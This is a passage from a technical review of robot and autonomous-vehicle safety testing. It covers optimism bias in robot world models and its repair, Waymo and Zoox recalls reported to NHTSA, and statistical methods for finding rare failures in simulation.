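MiraBench relies on basic physics to establish that an altered action would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead ran altered actions in a physics simulator. They used the same six kinds of change at several strengths, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. Even at the greatest strength, about half did. MiraBench used different robots and may have used harsher changes, but some of the actions it counted as failures could have succeeded.

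This left 484 verified failures in LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites. Xu and colleagues used them to test Cosmos Policy, a released model that controls a robot and predicts future images and a value, which is a score for how well the task will go. They counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success. The model predicted success for 79% of the failures and about 70% of the successes. Its AUROC was 0.497, so the value was no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes. Further training on the official data changed almost nothing.

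The likely cause is training data with few failures. Developers usually collect successful demonstrations and often discard failed ones. In such data, a cup nearly always rises after a gripper closes around it, so a model can predict the outcome from the scene and largely ignore the details of the action. This resembles the policy that learned to brake when the dashboard light came on.

Xu and colleagues give a short proof that the data allow this. Suppose each situation *x* appears with only one action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, there is another one,

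h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. The proof doesn't show that a network will learn to ignore actions, only that the data give it no reason not to.

That changes if the data contain a second action from the same situation with the opposite outcome. A predictor that ignores the action must give both cases the same probability of success, *p*. Its total error on the pair, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p). The minimum, at p = 0.5, is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring the error close to zero, so training now favours using the action.

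### Repair with executed alternatives

Xu and colleagues built a repair method, CureWM, on this idea. They take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a chosen moment onward, applying each kind of change at several strengths. They run every altered sequence and record what happens. Then they train the released model further on the original data, the verified failures and the altered sequences that still succeeded. For LIBERO-Goal, the altered sequences added 242 failures and 580 successes to the training data.

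The test set had 484 failures, all from other demonstrations. The main model scored 30.2% of them as successes, compared with 79.6% for a model given further training on official data alone. AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. But the share of successes scored as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. Most of that increase came from tilted wrists, where the share rose from 35% to 68%. The main model was the best of four trained with this method. Across the four, the share of failures scored as successes ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%.

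Collecting the policy's own failures would be simpler, but Xu and colleagues needed 8,000 simulated rollouts to get 238 of them because the policy was already good at these tasks. With equal numbers of failures, training on altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for training on the policy's own failures. The shared beginnings may explain the larger gap, but the two sets also contained different types of failure.

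The method also worked on a real robot arm in a small experiment. Over two tests of a cup task with 15 failures each, the number of predicted videos closer to success than to failure fell from 27 before the model was repaired to 10 afterwards. These counts depend on an automatic measure of image similarity. When three people judged the first 15, they saw success in 8 predictions before the repair and in none after it.

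The evidence is limited because only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations outside the official training data. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the repaired model is better at ranking policies, which is mainly what a developer would use it for.

### Optimism and false alarms together

A low optimism rate is easy to get by predicting failure every time. To see how the two kinds of error combine, let *u* be the share of real successes that a world model shows as failures, and *v* the share of real failures that it shows as successes. If a policy's real success rate is *s*, then

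predicted success rate = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)v

The table applies this formula to three imaginary policies, using the error rates from Xu and colleagues. It assumes that those rates, measured on altered demonstrations, also hold for a policy's own rollouts.

| Model and tasks | *u* | *v* | Predicted if real success is 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, before repair | 31.0% | 79.6% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
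| LIBERO-Goal, after repair | 38.0% | 30.2% | 59% | 46% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10, after repair | 99.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Before repair, the world model would give the worst policy the highest score. After repair, it ranks the policies correctly but greatly underestimates the good policy's performance. On LIBERO-10, another suite, the repaired model has almost no optimism bias, but it predicts failure for nearly everything and again ranks the policies incorrectly. Its AUROC there is 0.493.

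Xu and colleagues also showed that a careless repair can look good to a developer who checks only optimism. They labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, compared with 17% when the labels were correct. But the model also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and it separated success from failure far less well on the test data.

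### Why the bias can go either way

The formula also helps to reconcile the Veo results with the others. A good policy has many successes that the model can wrongly predict as failures and few failures that it can wrongly predict as successes, so its predicted score tends to be too low. A weak policy's score tends to be too high for the opposite reason. If both error rates are 20%, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time gets a predicted score of 68%, while one that succeeds 20% of the time gets 32%. If the error rates are the same for every policy and add up to less than 100%, the predicted scores rise in a straight line with the real success rates, so Pearson's *r* is 1 despite both errors. If they add up to more than 100%, as they did on LIBERO-Goal before repair, the line slopes downwards and *r* is −1.

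In the Veo study, the model probably turned more real successes into failures than real failures into successes. An object that appears from nowhere can ruin a good grasp, and a slow attempt that would have succeeded may not finish within eight seconds. This is a plausible explanation for the low scores, but it isn't established, because Choromanski and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately. Low overall scores also don't rule out optimism bias, because the model could still be showing many real failures as successes.

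Other studies show the optimistic side. Liu and colleagues found that two unrepaired world models overestimated success mainly for weaker versions of a policy, which made good and bad versions look more alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, report the following line for baseline predictions on simulated two-armed tasks:

predicted = 0.919 × real + 0.087

By this line, a real success rate of 10% becomes 18%, and 90% becomes 91%. Matching the line to the formula above gives a *v* of about 9% and a *u* close to zero. This means the baseline turned about one failure in eleven into a success and hardly ever turned a success into a failure.

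Ma and colleagues compared world models with real robots on four tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries. The models from a public competition often overestimated success, and two of the three examined in detail were clearly overconfident. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, stayed closer to the real rates. Its training data included policy rollouts, and the team's benchmark contains both successes and failures. This fits the explanation that missing failures cause the bias. However, the same team built the model, the benchmark and the automatic judge, so an independent comparison would be valuable. They also say that more work is needed to reduce optimism about failures involving contact.

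Even modest error rates in a world model are a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and the world model shows 2% of successes as failures and half of all failures as successes. In 100,000 simulated rollouts, about 2,050 videos would show a failure, but only 50 of those failures would be real. Testers would have to sort through the other 2,000, and they would miss the 50 real failures shown as successes.

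### Correcting the videos themselves

Executing altered actions takes time, so Li, Li and colleagues tried to avoid it. They altered recorded movements, generated the results with the world model and had people label visible mistakes, such as an object floating after a missed grasp. They then trained a second model to spot these mistakes and used its scores to retrain the world model. In 160 tests with altered actions, the share of videos with a visible interaction mistake fell from 48% to 6%. On the two-armed tasks, the average error in the success rate was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

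This approach needs no new robot failures, but a plausible video can still be wrong. If a gripper holds a wet glass weakly, the glass could plausibly slip or stay put, and a judge that sees only the video can't tell which would really happen. Liu and colleagues instead compare several segments of generated video with a recording of the same actions. Their method raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.849 on one LIBERO suite, but it depends on recordings of what the robot did.

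*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for when a developer should trust a world model to choose an action. The check combines the model's measured error with how well the training data cover the actions being considered. Regret is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. In a simulated pushing task, average regret was 0.06 for choices that passed the check and 0.38 for the rest. The visual quality of the model's videos didn't separate good choices from bad ones.

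Kim and colleagues found that giving rare examples more weight in training helps when the data contain a few of them. If the data contain none, someone has to carry out the action and record the result. Developers can easily do this for a dropped cup, but for a robot arm striking a child they would have to use dummies, so the predictions may be least reliable for the most serious injuries.

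## Robotaxi failures found in service

Some hazards are discovered only when a driverless car encounters them on a public road. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually involves updating the software or limiting where the cars may drive, without bringing them to a garage. The reports are useful evidence about testing because each describes a fault that remained after the company had judged its cars ready for the road.

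The table covers five recalls by Waymo and one by Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, not just those that failed.

| Company and filing date | What the cars did | Events reported | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
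| Waymo, May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | At least 13 | 3,871 | Software update, 16–29 June |
| Zoox, July 2026 | Drove into smoke at a fire scene | 1 | 105 | Software update, 15 July |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
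| Waymo, November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | At least 1, a collision | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November |

### Detecting a hazard and responding to it

The flood recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the software detected that the water might be impassable and slowed the car but did not stop it. The mistake was in how the software responded, so better detection alone would not have helped.

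Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This makes floods rarer in the cars' operating distribution but doesn't improve how the software handles them. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the full remedy and told it to file an amended report.

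Zoox issued its recall at least partly because of a detection problem. On 20 June an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. This happened in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* (2026). A remote worker guided the car as it backed out, and the emergency crew put out traffic cones only after that. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

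Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but with only 105 cars, that is weak evidence that such events are rare. The head of NHTSA had written to robotaxi companies about the wider problem. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the agency had documented several robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

The hand-signal recall involved an unusual sequence of events. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. A car could pass many tests with an officer in plain view and still make this mistake. To catch it, testers would need to combine hand signals with an obstruction, and the number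 of these combinations grows very quickly.

### One error in many cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car mishandles a road closure, the next is likely to do the same, whereas human drivers mostly miss closure signs independently of each other. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists five events in Phoenix on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

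Suppose every human driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly entering any closure, independently of other drivers. Suppose also that the robotaxis in a fleet, which share the same software, all enter the same 1 in every 1,000 closures and avoid the rest. The average error rate is the same. But if seven vehicles reach each closure, the chance that two or more human drivers enter it is only about 1 in 48,000, while the chance that all seven robotaxis enter is 1 in 1,000. Seven cars in a closure are presumably harder for a road crew to deal with than one.

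Shared errors also make test results less informative. The fleet might pass each of 100 closures 3,000 times without a mistake. But if the software fails at a given closure either every time or never, those 300,000 passes amount to only 100 independent trials. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of closures where the software fails is then about 3%, not 1 in 100,000. Running one simulated closure thousands of times has the same weakness.

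Real closures vary more than this because traffic and light change from one car to the next. Waymo doesn't report how many cars handled the same closures correctly, or whether each day's events happened at one site, so it isn't possible to calculate how strongly the errors were linked.

Shared software also has a major advantage over human drivers because one repair can reach every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days.

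### How an update created the school-bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to two parts of its software that interacted badly. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and drive it past the stop arm to clear the way.

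The fault appeared only with that release, so driving on earlier versions could not have revealed it. A developer who reran only the tests that seemed relevant to the change might have left out school buses. This is a reason to repeat the full set of safety tests for every release, even when most of the code is the same.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation that month after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus.

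Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At more than a million rides a month, that is fewer than one citation per 140,000 rides. But illegal passes were common enough around school buses that Austin's school district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The two counts differ partly because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

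These failures were also unusually easy to catch. In one later incident, the Austin bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. Few other hazards are recorded independently, so a company's own monitoring may be the only way to discover similar mistakes elsewhere.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what it calls "successful validation". It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The Austin district disagreed, reporting five more incidents in November after Waymo had said the updates resolved the problem. Some of those might have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

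That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

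Cars had been moving on to avoid blocking a bus, and the update was meant to stop this. In January the car moved on after a person gave it a wrong answer, so the update may have completely removed the original cause but left another way for the same violation to happen. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others it is investigating in Austin.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had stopped their school bus safety violations. According to the agency's opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports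 that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

The fix may have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. If there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 24 in the next 24 weeks of school, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Waymo points out that it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on somebody reporting the car.

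Even a halved rate would be disappointing for a repair that Waymo had validated. A convincing validation would begin by replaying the recorded encounters with the old and new software to check that the update removes the known fault. Testers would then vary the road layout, the bus's position and other drivers' behaviour to look for other causes. They would also need to include wrong answers from remote workers, since a test with only correct answers would have missed what happened in January. Finally, they would need to check for side effects, such as cars obstructing buses, which the original feature was meant to prevent.

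Road results should then be measured per encounter with a stopped bus. If the old software illegally passed 1 bus in 500, about 1,500 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the new software was better. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 15,000 such encounters. Waymo's recall report gives the number of citations but not the number of encounters, so readers cannot tell how strong its evidence was.

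### Repeated repairs for closed freeways

Waymo has had similar trouble with closed freeways. After the Phoenix events in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures. The seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes the following month, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo reported to NHTSA that, in the Bay Area failures, the software may not have recognised the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both possibilities, and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

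*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo had released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The cars in the three 9 November events entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

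California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that incident to 5 November, before the latest update, so it may be separate from the three events on 9 November.

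Each of these repairs could have fixed the situation it was designed for. The Phoenix cars missed signs on ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones. In another recent case, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, which is a moving closure without cones. A repair tested only on recordings of past closures could easily fail on a new kind. Waymo has now stopped freeway service everywhere while it works on a fix, which is the safest response but leaves the software problem unsolved.

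### Good crash rates and specific failures

Waymo's overall crash record is still very good. The company reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, which depends on its choice of human benchmark but is too large to dismiss.

The recalls hardly affect that figure because Waymo reported no crashes from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane events. If illegally passing a stopped school bus carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child, a fleet could do it 30 times and still have a 97% chance of hitting nobody. Each pass would be far more dangerous than ordinary driving, but the crash rate would probably not reflect that. Tracking the rates of illegal passes and construction-zone entries would reveal the problem much sooner.

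A list of recalls doesn't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, because nobody files a national recall report when one human driver ignores a stop arm. Five human drivers also passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. If Waymo's comparison is even roughly right, replacing its cars with human drivers would probably increase the number of serious injuries.

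But an average doesn't show who faces the remaining risk. A fleet could prevent many collisions at ordinary intersections and still be more dangerous than human drivers around road crews. A rule based only on overall risk would allow this, though the road crews might reasonably object. Regulators need evidence about specific dangers as well as average risk, particularly when a simple restriction, such as keeping cars off freeways at first, can remove a specific danger while keeping most of the benefit.

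NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. That case is separate from the school-bus incidents and isn't evidence that the school-bus fault caused an injury.

### What simulation had covered

The public evidence doesn't show that each recall exposed a gap in simulation. Waymo and Zoox don't mention simulation in their reports on school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke. Waymo refers to "successful validation" of the school-bus update but doesn't describe the tests.

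*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo prepared for freeways by creating synthetic scenarios that varied its car's behaviour, the actions of others and environmental conditions. These scenarios could have included lane closures, but the description is too general to tell whether they did. Two months before the flood incident, Waymo demonstrated a flooded street in its world model. This shows that it could generate such a scene, but not that it had tested its driving software on flooded 40 mph roads.

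A recall could have several explanations for why simulation didn't prevent the failure. Testers may never have simulated the condition, or the simulator may have got an important detail wrong, such as how smoke affects a sensor. They may have run the right test, but only on an earlier release. Or they may have seen the failure and judged it too rare or too mild to delay deployment. Simulating more scenarios would help if testers had missed the condition, but it would do little if the company had already found the failure and accepted it. NHTSA could distinguish these cases by requiring companies to state in each recall report whether they had simulated the condition, on which software release, and with what result.

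## Searching simulation for rare failures

Even when a simulator includes lane closures, hand signals and smoke, testers still have to find the combinations that make a particular car fail. There are too many to try them all, and most are harmless, so researchers have built search algorithms that steer a simulator towards failures. In 2026, two of these algorithms made a commercial driverless truck crash in simulation, while 2,000 random tests of the same manoeuvre produced no crashes. Neither search showed how often the truck would crash on a road.

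### Finding, mapping and estimating

A developer might want a single failure, a map of the different types of failure, or an estimate of the failure probability. A single failure is the easiest to find, and any search method will do, because engineers can start a repair from one crash they can replay. Mapping is harder because the search has to keep looking for new types of failure instead of repeatedly finding crashes with the same cause. Estimating a failure probability also requires the operating distribution, which describes how often each dangerous condition occurs.

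Success at one of these can easily be mistaken for success at another. An algorithm that crashes a car in 95% of its runs is very good at finding failures, but the 95% doesn't measure how risky the car is, because the algorithm picked the conditions.

### The cost of random sampling

The simplest method is to draw conditions at random from the operating distribution, run the simulator and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. If the true failure probability is *p* and testers make *N* independent runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

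ε = √[(1 − p) / (Np)]

For small *p*, this means N ≈ 1/(pε²). Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% therefore takes about 10 million runs. They would contain about 100 failures, and a random count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes far fewer runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 are enough if none of them fails.

At one second per run, 10 million runs would keep one computer busy for 116 days. A company with a large computing cluster could do that occasionally, but probably not for every software release. The problem is harder in aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) considers near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If the probability is one in a billion per encounter, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters.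 By the formula above, reducing the error to 10% would take 100 billion.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability density of condition *x* in the operating distribution, and q(x) its density in the distribution that testers choose. Each failure then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

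P = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it succeeds. If testers make a condition 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the chosen distribution can produce every condition that leads to failure.

Suppose a robot's sensor error follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the robot fails whenever the error exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so random sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative error. Testers could instead draw sensor errors from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of 4. About half the runs would then fail, and each failure would be weighted by exp(8 − 4x), where x is the sensor error, to correct for the change in distribution. A failure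 at 4 counts as 0.00034, and one at 5 as 0.000006. The average over all runs, with successes counted as 0, estimates the original failure probability. This method needs about 450 runs for the same 10% relative error, roughly 7,000 times fewer than random sampling.

However, the 10% covers only sampling randomness. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the true failure probability is about 14 in 100,000, or 4.4 times larger. The test would still give 3.2 in 100,000, and extra runs would only make testers more confident in the wrong answer. A thousand recorded sensor errors would probably reveal that the curve was 10% too narrow. But they would be unlikely to include any errors above 4, so they couldn't confirm that the curve's shape is right that far out.

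Aviation has unusually good data for modelling encounters between aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers built such models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft, they may have to rely on expert judgement, as companies that make household robots usually do.

### Learning where to sample

In the example, testers knew in advance that failures lie above 4. With a real policy, they have to find where the failures lie, and one way is the cross-entropy method. Testers run a batch of simulations, pick out the most dangerous few per cent, shift the sampling distribution towards them and repeat. They then use the final distribution for importance sampling.

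O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) described an early application to driving in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six cars on about 2 km of a Californian highway, with models trained on recorded traffic driving the five cars around the one under test. They scored the danger of each run by its shortest time to collision. The search shifted toward runs in which the other cars boxed in the car under test and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

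The guided search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, a far smaller gain than in the one-dimensional example. For the rarest events that O'Kelly and colleagues measured with a lidar-based policy, 100,000 guided runs gave an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 per 100,000, compared with 2.0 ± 1.4 for the same number of random runs. But learning where to sample had already taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Using all 600,000 runs for random sampling would have reduced the error to about 0.5, so in this case the guided search was less precise for the same total number of runs.

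The method did better with a camera-based policy, where the search took only 20,000 runs. Another 50,000 guided runs then gave an estimate of 5.9 ± 1.8 failures per 100,000 runs, while 50,000 random runs gave 11.3 ± 4.6.

### Unstable weights and missed regions

The gain was smaller partly because each of these driving scenes took about 500 numbers to describe. The weight of a run is then roughly a product of 500 ratios, which can become extremely large or small. If a search shifts 500 independent, normally distributed inputs by a fifth of a standard deviation each, the average squared weight rises from 1 to e²⁰, about 485 million, even if none of the inputs affects the failure. The estimate then depends on a few runs with huge weights. Most tests will contain none of these runs, so the estimate is usually too low. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far their search could move partly for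 this reason.

A search can also miss a whole region of failures. Suppose the robot in the earlier example also fails when the sensor error is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000, but a test centred on 4 will almost never draw an error eight standard deviations away. Its 450 runs will still give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10%, and the results won't reveal the missed failures. If a run landed at −4, its weight would be e²⁴, so it would count as about 26 billion failures.

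Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prevent such weights with a defensive mixture. They draw a fraction α of the runs from the targeted distribution and the rest from ordinary operation. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if testers split the runs equally. The ordinary runs could still easily miss the failures below −4, so the method also needs an upper bound that allows for missed failures. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

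Z + √[2V ln(2/β)/N] + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)]

where *Z* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the variance of the weighted results. The last term doesn't depend on what the test found. With 95% confidence and an equal split, bringing that term alone down to 1 in 100,000 takes about 1.7 million runs. This is more than the 300,000 random runs that would be enough if none of them failed, so the method is better suited to moderately rare failures than to extremely rare ones.

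### Gaussian-process boundary search

Dietrich and colleagues choose which conditions to target using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untested conditions from nearby tested ones and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They supply a range of starting conditions and a simulator that returns pass or fail. The algorithm usually tests next where the predicted outcome is close to fifty-fifty or very uncertain, and occasionally picks a point at random. It then updates the model and repeats, which produces an approximate boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The researchers draw a simple shape around the unsafe side and use it as the targeted part of the mixture.

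They tried this on one car following another, the example DNV uses to explain the method. A simplified model in which the following car could brake at 8 m/s² had given a set of safe speeds and distances. When they tested this set with braking of only 3 m/s², 0.845% of the starting conditions led to a collision, nearly all of them in a thin strip at the edge of the set. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the upper bound and the true value shrank about tenfold, whereas random sampling would shrink it only about threefold.

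The gain almost disappeared for a simulated drone whose state has 12 variables. The learned region missed some of the failures, and a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for random sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. Gaussian processes generally work less well as the number of conditions grows, because nearby tested points become scarce. Both examples have failure rates around 1%, so they don't show how well the method would find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

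### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Testers choose a danger score, such as how close a car comes to a collision, and set increasingly strict levels. If E₁ to E₅ are the events of reaching each level, and E₅ is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E₅ given E₄)

If a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but testers never have to estimate a probability smaller than 0.1.

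One search method starts with random runs and keeps the most dangerous tenth. It then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to generate more runs at that level, making small random changes to the conditions of the runs it kept. It accepts a change only if the new run is still dangerous enough, and it favours conditions that are more common in the operating distribution. It keeps the most dangerous tenth again and repeats these steps until it reaches actual failures. The output is a failure probability and a collection of failing runs.

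With 4,500 independent runs at each of the five levels, or 22,500 in total, the error would be about 10%. In practice each run resembles the one it came from, so testers need more runs, but probably still far fewer than 10 million.

The method's weak point is the danger score. The levels lead towards the failure when a car gets gradually closer to a collision as traffic becomes denser. But the search may never find a camera fault that makes the car swerve off an empty road, because no near misses lead up to it. Song and colleagues describe a version that Ji and colleagues published in 2025, which uses recorded car-following data to keep the scenarios realistic. The practitioners they consulted at a car company already used similar techniques but found them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

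### Adaptive stress testing and diffusion

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to make the policy fail. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first uses. Testers supply a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model for disturbances, such as errors in the perceived position of a nearby car. The adversary chooses a disturbance at each time step. It learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

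In a typical version, the adversary receives log p(a) at each step, so unlikely disturbances cost it more. If the run ends without a collision, it also pays a penalty of

A + c × d_min

where *A* and *c* are constants and d_min is the shortest distance between the vehicles during the run. The distance term rewards near misses, which gives the adversary something to improve on before it has caused its first crash. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a perfectly trained adversary would find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision.

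In practice, many adversaries suffer from mode collapse, repeating one way of causing a failure instead of finding others. The search also does not estimate the probability of failure.

Diffusion-based failure sampling is meant to find a wider variety of failures. It takes the same inputs but trains a diffusion model to produce whole sequences of disturbances. Testers start with random sequences, keep those that brought the vehicles closest together, train the model on them and use it to generate new ones. After several rounds, the model produces a varied set of dangerous sequences. This method needs more simulation per crash than a well-trained adversary. Like subset simulation, it also depends on near misses leading towards the failures that matter.

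### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers tested both methods mainly on simple driving models. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, which applies both methods to a commercial truck's planning software. In the simulated test, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position.

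| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours |

Training each guided method took another 1,000 runs, which lasted 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 hours for diffusion. In the final test, computing still cost only about two cents per collision for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for diffusion. For a developer who wants examples to study, both methods are clearly better than random sampling.

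The results are compatible with a very safe truck. If the crash probability under the assumed errors were 1 in 10,000, random sampling would have an 82% chance of finding no crashes in 2,000 runs. Warner and colleagues don't reweight the guided crashes to estimate this probability, so the table can't show whether the probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

Many of the crashes found by adaptive stress testing required very improbable errors. Its crash sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion, so diffusion found far more plausible failures. But plausibility depends on the error model, which scores the error at each moment separately. Under such a model, a sensor has a near-zero probability of placing a car two metres too far left for several seconds, even though a misaligned camera could cause this error.

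Warner and colleagues treat their model of sensor errors as a safety requirement, so they don't have to measure the real errors. If a sensor's errors are no larger than the model allows, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in the test. This is a sensible way to set a specification, but someone still has to show that the real sensors meet it, including in fog and after months of vibration.

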